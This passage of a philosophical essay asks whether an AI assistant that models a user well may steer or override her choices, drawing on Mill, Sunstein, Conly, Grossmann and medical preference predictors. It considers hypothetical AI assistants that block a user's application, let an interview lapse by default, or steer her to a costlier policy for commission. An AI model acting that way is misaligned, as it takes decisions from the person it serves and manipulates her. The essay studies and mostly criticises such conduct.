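The first study comes closest to showing that people lose a skill they stop using, but it concerns mathematics, where there is a right answer. In the same experiment, students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The second study measured speed and the third measured self-assessment. None tested whether people became worse at deciding what matters to them, and none followed people for close to ten years. A better test would give a random half of a group of volunteers a Choice Engine for several years and then take it away. It would then compare how well the two halves handled a new decision, judged by standards the volunteers had stated themselves.

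Some decisions also give people very little practice. Ruth will choose a pension fund a few times in her life and won't know for decades how well she chose. If she hands that choice to an engine, she loses little skill and might spend the time thinking about her mother's care. She gets more useful practice from decisions that recur and have quick results, such as how to plan her week.

Many people would rather not make certain choices about their health or retirement, and some would pay to avoid them. According to the abstract of Sunstein's work on the subject in The Living Library's *Choosing Not to Choose*, an institution that insists they choose anyway may well be acting paternalistically. Someone who took Ruth's Choice Engine away to strengthen her character would also be interfering for her own good without her consent. So McCord's argument can be a reason to warn her about relying on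 the engine or to design it differently, but it can't easily justify forbidding her to use it.

Mill's claim about practice also makes the case for freedom depend on facts, though not the same facts as who knows best. If an engine could strengthen her judgement, for instance by making her commit to an answer before showing its own, most of McCord's objection would no longer apply. Feinberg's objection would still apply if anyone forced her to use the engine.

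### Paternalism that works

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that because people so often choose means that defeat their own ends, leaving them to do so is a poor way of respecting them. She goes beyond nudges and supports some outright bans, such as one on cigarettes. A ban must prevent something that conflicts with people's own long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and there must be no less burdensome measure that works as well. She argues that such bans insult no one because they reflect an accurate view of how people in general reason, including those who write the rules.

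Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defends a broader principle. Very roughly, if interfering with a person really would be best for her and would wrong nobody else, then her own good is a valid reason to do it. Hanna can count her resentment, her loss of control and any lack of practice in deciding for herself as bad for her. But he rejects the idea that a competent person's refusal rules out her own good as a reason to interfere.

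This position makes Feinberg's line between voluntary and involuntary choices harder to defend. Suppose two men approach the unsafe bridge. One has no idea that it might collapse, and the other has just heard about the danger and shrugged. Saving the first from drowning is an excellent reason to grab him. If drowning is just as bad for the second, it seems odd that saving him counts for nothing once his understanding passes some threshold. A defender of sovereignty can answer that the second man has made a decision, and that this makes a large moral difference even if the psychological difference is small, just as a contract binds someone who barely understood it.

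Conly and Hanna would both let a good enough model justify a great deal of steering, but no one has shown that any current model meets their demanding conditions for a decision like Ruth's. Conly's best cases are like smoking, where nearly everyone wants to stay alive and healthy and officials can measure whether a ban helps. Teachers have many different aims in changing careers, and nobody has yet run even the simpler test of whether a model predicts their satisfaction better than they do. So even someone who accepts either book would not yet be justified in blocking Ruth's application.

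### The opt-out defence

Sunstein thinks nudges can provide most of the benefit of steering people without coercing them. He says in strategy+business' *It's all Cass Sunstein's default* that a nudge has to be something people "can easily decline or avoid". He also argues that steering is unavoidable. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture Ethical Considerations*, he writes that the weather, customs and markets all nudge people, so objecting to nudging as such is pointless. For example, an employer has to make either joining the pension plan or staying out of it the default.

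Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that the employer has a third option, which is to ask everyone and wait for an answer. That takes people's time, and nobody could do it for every choice, so some defaults will remain. But Koralus denies that an accidental default is the same as one designed to change behaviour. Many old cities grew up without a plan, so the fact that they have streets doesn't show that urban planning is inevitable. He adds that a liberal government in particular needs the distinction between acting and leaving alone, because there are many things it is not allowed to stop.

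He also doubts that wording and order sway people as easily as popular books suggest. Some researchers have even argued that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for unpublished studies. If most nudges are that weak, they threaten autonomy less than Enoch fears and help people less than Sunstein hopes.

Personalised software could make nudges stronger. Sunstein (2024) cites a proposal by Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler to target a nudge only at the consumers who would gain a lot from it. Such targeting would spare many people a pointless nudge. But a company could use the same methods to find the default that Ruth is least likely to change. An opt-out protects her to the extent that she would notice the default and opt out if she disagreed, and a company with a good model of her may know in advance that she won't. If 3 per cent of users opt out, the other 97 per cent may be content,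 or the company may have predicted very well who doesn't read settings pages.

The defence is strongest when the default is easy to see and to reverse. A default fund that Ruth can change next month leaves her nearly as free as before. If the assistant lets an interview invitation lapse unless she objects by tonight, she can opt out, but she can't reverse the default after that.

### Informing, advising, setting a default and overriding

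"Steering" covers very different things an assistant could do about the publisher's job. It could tell Ruth about the firm's debts, or say that it predicts she would regret taking the job and recommend that she stay in teaching. It could decline the interview on her behalf unless she objects, or it could block her application. All the writers discussed here would allow the first. Their positions seem to have the following consequences for the other three.

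| Position | Recommending that she stay | Declining the interview unless she objects | Blocking her application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feinberg, Groll | Yes, since she still decides | Only with her permission | No, while she is competent and knows the main facts |
| Enoch | Yes, if it works by giving her reasons | At some cost to her autonomy, which the benefits might outweigh | At a greater cost, because she loses the final say |
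| McCord | Yes, if she does the weighing | Not as a habit | No |
| Sunstein | Yes | Yes, if she can easily reverse it and would judge herself better off | Only on strong evidence of serious harm |
| Conly, Hanna | Yes | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works and is worth the cost to her |

The user's permission changes the second column most. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their own longer-term goals, which isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces the goals. But it matters what the user agreed to. Ruth might give her assistant a clear instruction, such as to turn down any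 job that would mean working weekends. Ticking a box that lets it "act in your best interest" would leave the company to decide nearly everything about what that means.

The four actions also overlap. An assistant that informs someone has to select facts, and if it always mentions the debts first and the salary last, it is partly nudging. Enoch gives the example of an employer who offers staff good reasons to save more, but in a deep voice because people trust deep voices. He says the staff's decision then rests partly on the reasons and partly on the voice. Advice can also become something like overriding if the person has stopped questioning it.

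Koralus proposes that assistants recommend less and ask more, on the model of Socratic dialogue. An assistant would ask Ruth what she expects to be different in sales and what would change her mind. This would exercise her judgement, as McCord wants, but it would take longer than a recommendation. It would also reduce the risk of hidden steering without removing it, because the designers would still choose the questions.

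### Whose good the model serves

A company that knows Ruth better than she knows herself may still lack the interest in her welfare that Mill thought each person has in their own. If it funds a feed or a free assistant with advertising, or takes a commission on what users buy, it has to please advertisers and sellers as well as users, and knowing more about Ruth can then make its advice worse for her.

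| Policy | Yearly value to Ruth | Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $500 | $0 |
| B | $430 | $60 |
| C | $250 | $150 |

If Ruth compares policies and finds that the recommendation is more than $100 worse than the best one, she will refuse it and leave, which costs the company $200 in future business. A company that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will compare expects to lose $25 by recommending C (0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200), so it recommends B and earns $60. Now suppose the company learns from an accurate user model that the chance is only 5 per cent. It then expects to earn $132.50 by recommending C, so it uses this prediction to steer Ruth to C, and she ends up $180 a year worse off than with B.

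A ban on commissions would remove this incentive, but a study without commissions suggests that it wouldn't make the people in charge neutral. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) let some participants, called Choice Architects, decide whether a stranger could choose freely between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average, or would have one of the options imposed on him. The architect always knew the lottery's odds. In one experiment, the stranger learned about the odds by watching the lottery play out a varying number of times. In the other, he knew either the exact odds or nothing about them.

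Architects intervened over 60 per cent less often when strangers had full knowledge than when strangers had none. Those who did intervene tended to impose the option they preferred themselves. About 80 per cent of architects who could inform the stranger did so, but those who imposed an option were 29.7 percentage points less likely to. About 3.3 per cent seem to have kept the stranger ignorant to have an excuse for intervening.

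Grossmann describes the architects' motives with a simple formula:

*W*(*z*) = *φU*(*z*) + (1 − *φ*)*V*(*z*)

*W* is how good the architect thinks it is to impose option *z*. *U* is 1 if she prefers that option herself and 0 if she doesn't, *V* is the same for the stranger, and *φ* is the weight she gives to her own preference. He estimates *φ* at about one-third. If her behaviour had no randomness, an architect with that weight would follow the stranger's preference whenever she knew it. When she had to guess, she would choose her own favourite over the other option if she thought there was more than a 25 per cent chance that the stranger shared it.

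The experiments varied what the stranger knew, not how well the architect understood the lottery, so they don't show whether people intervene more as they become better informed. One treatment is still relevant to user models because Grossmann told architects which option the stranger would have wanted with full information, which is what a perfect Choice Engine would supply. The architects used this knowledge, but their own preference seemed to matter about as much. They also leaned towards the safe option. They imposed it 79.6 per cent of the time when both they and the stranger preferred it, but imposed the lottery only 52.2 per cent of the time when both preferred the lottery. Grossmann suggests that they may have wanted to avoid causing regret.

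Choosing a career is very different from taking a small gamble in a laboratory. But if the same tendency holds for careers, the designers of Ruth's assistant might favour teaching to protect themselves, since nobody would blame them if she stayed and was mildly bored. The drop in interventions also shows that people readily tie freedom to knowledge. If most people think this way, a widely believed claim that models know better could make them more willing to accept interference, whether or not it would be justified.

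### Patients who can still decide

Medicine is a harder test of these arguments than careers are, because doctors already decide for some patients and are forbidden to decide for others. According to *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023), Mill's ban on interfering with people for their own good has become "almost axiomatic in bioethics". Patient preference predictors are meant for people who can't decide for themselves, and the usual argument for them is that relatives guess wrong about what the patient would want. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) warns that the same reasoning might extend to patients who can decide. The commentary doesn't recommend overruling competent patients, but points out that the argument for predictors reopens the question of whether doctors should.

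1. Relatives' reports of what a patient wants are often biased.
2. Where a predictor is more accurate than a biased report, doctors should rely on the predictor.
3. Competent patients' reports of what they want can be biased too, by fear or by a misunderstanding of the treatment.
4. So where a predictor is more accurate than a competent patient, doctors should rely on the predictor.

Groll's distinction blocks the fourth step. A relative who says that Carl wouldn't want surgery is offering evidence, and doctors may prefer better evidence. When Bob says no, he is refusing, not giving a report that a predictor could improve on. If Carl had once been competent and left instructions, Groll would treat those as Carl's decision too. A prediction, however accurate, differs from such instructions because nobody has decided anything. Doctors can use it to estimate what a patient would probably have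 said, but it is useful only when they can't ask.

Someone who thinks doctors should follow patients' wishes only because patients know their own good best has no such answer. For them, the slide from relatives to patients is a real danger, and the only protection is that predictors aren't yet accurate enough. Conly and Hanna might accept the conclusion in some cases, if overruling the patient did her more good than harm, even counting the fear, distrust and loss of control.

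Even a hospital that accepts Groll's view could end up overruling competent patients indirectly. Doctors must respect a refusal only if the patient is competent, and a surprising refusal can make them doubt that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients refuse a treatment and 50 of them aren't competent to decide. A predictor forecasts that 30 of those 50 would normally have accepted the treatment, along with 190 of the other 950. If the hospital treats a mismatch between refusal and forecast as a warning sign of incompetence, it will flag 220 patients, of whom 190, or 86 per cent, are competent.

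A flag that leads to another conversation could do some good, because the doctor might discover that a patient has mistaken a temporary tube for a permanent one. But if flagged patients had to prove their competence before anyone respected their refusal, they would lose much of the authority that Bob has. Doyle's standard for setting aside what people say about their own minds suggests that the doctor should have to explain how this patient had gone wrong, such as through delirium or a false belief about the operation, and a mismatch with the model doesn't explain that.

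Respecting people's wishes also involves more than deciding whether they are competent. Disability advocates argue that people with cognitive disabilities should get support to make their own decisions rather than have a surrogate decide for them. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* replies that for people with lifelong severe or profound disabilities, a surrogate's decision often expresses more respect. Groll's view of Carl leaves room for a middle position, because he thinks a person can fall short of medical competence and still have enough of a picture of how his life should go for his wishes to count in their own right. A predictor trained on such a patient's past reactions might help a surrogate understand what he is objecting to, such as the needle rather than the treatment. But if he is pushing the needle away now, his surrogate can see that herself and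 has to take it into account, whatever the model predicted.
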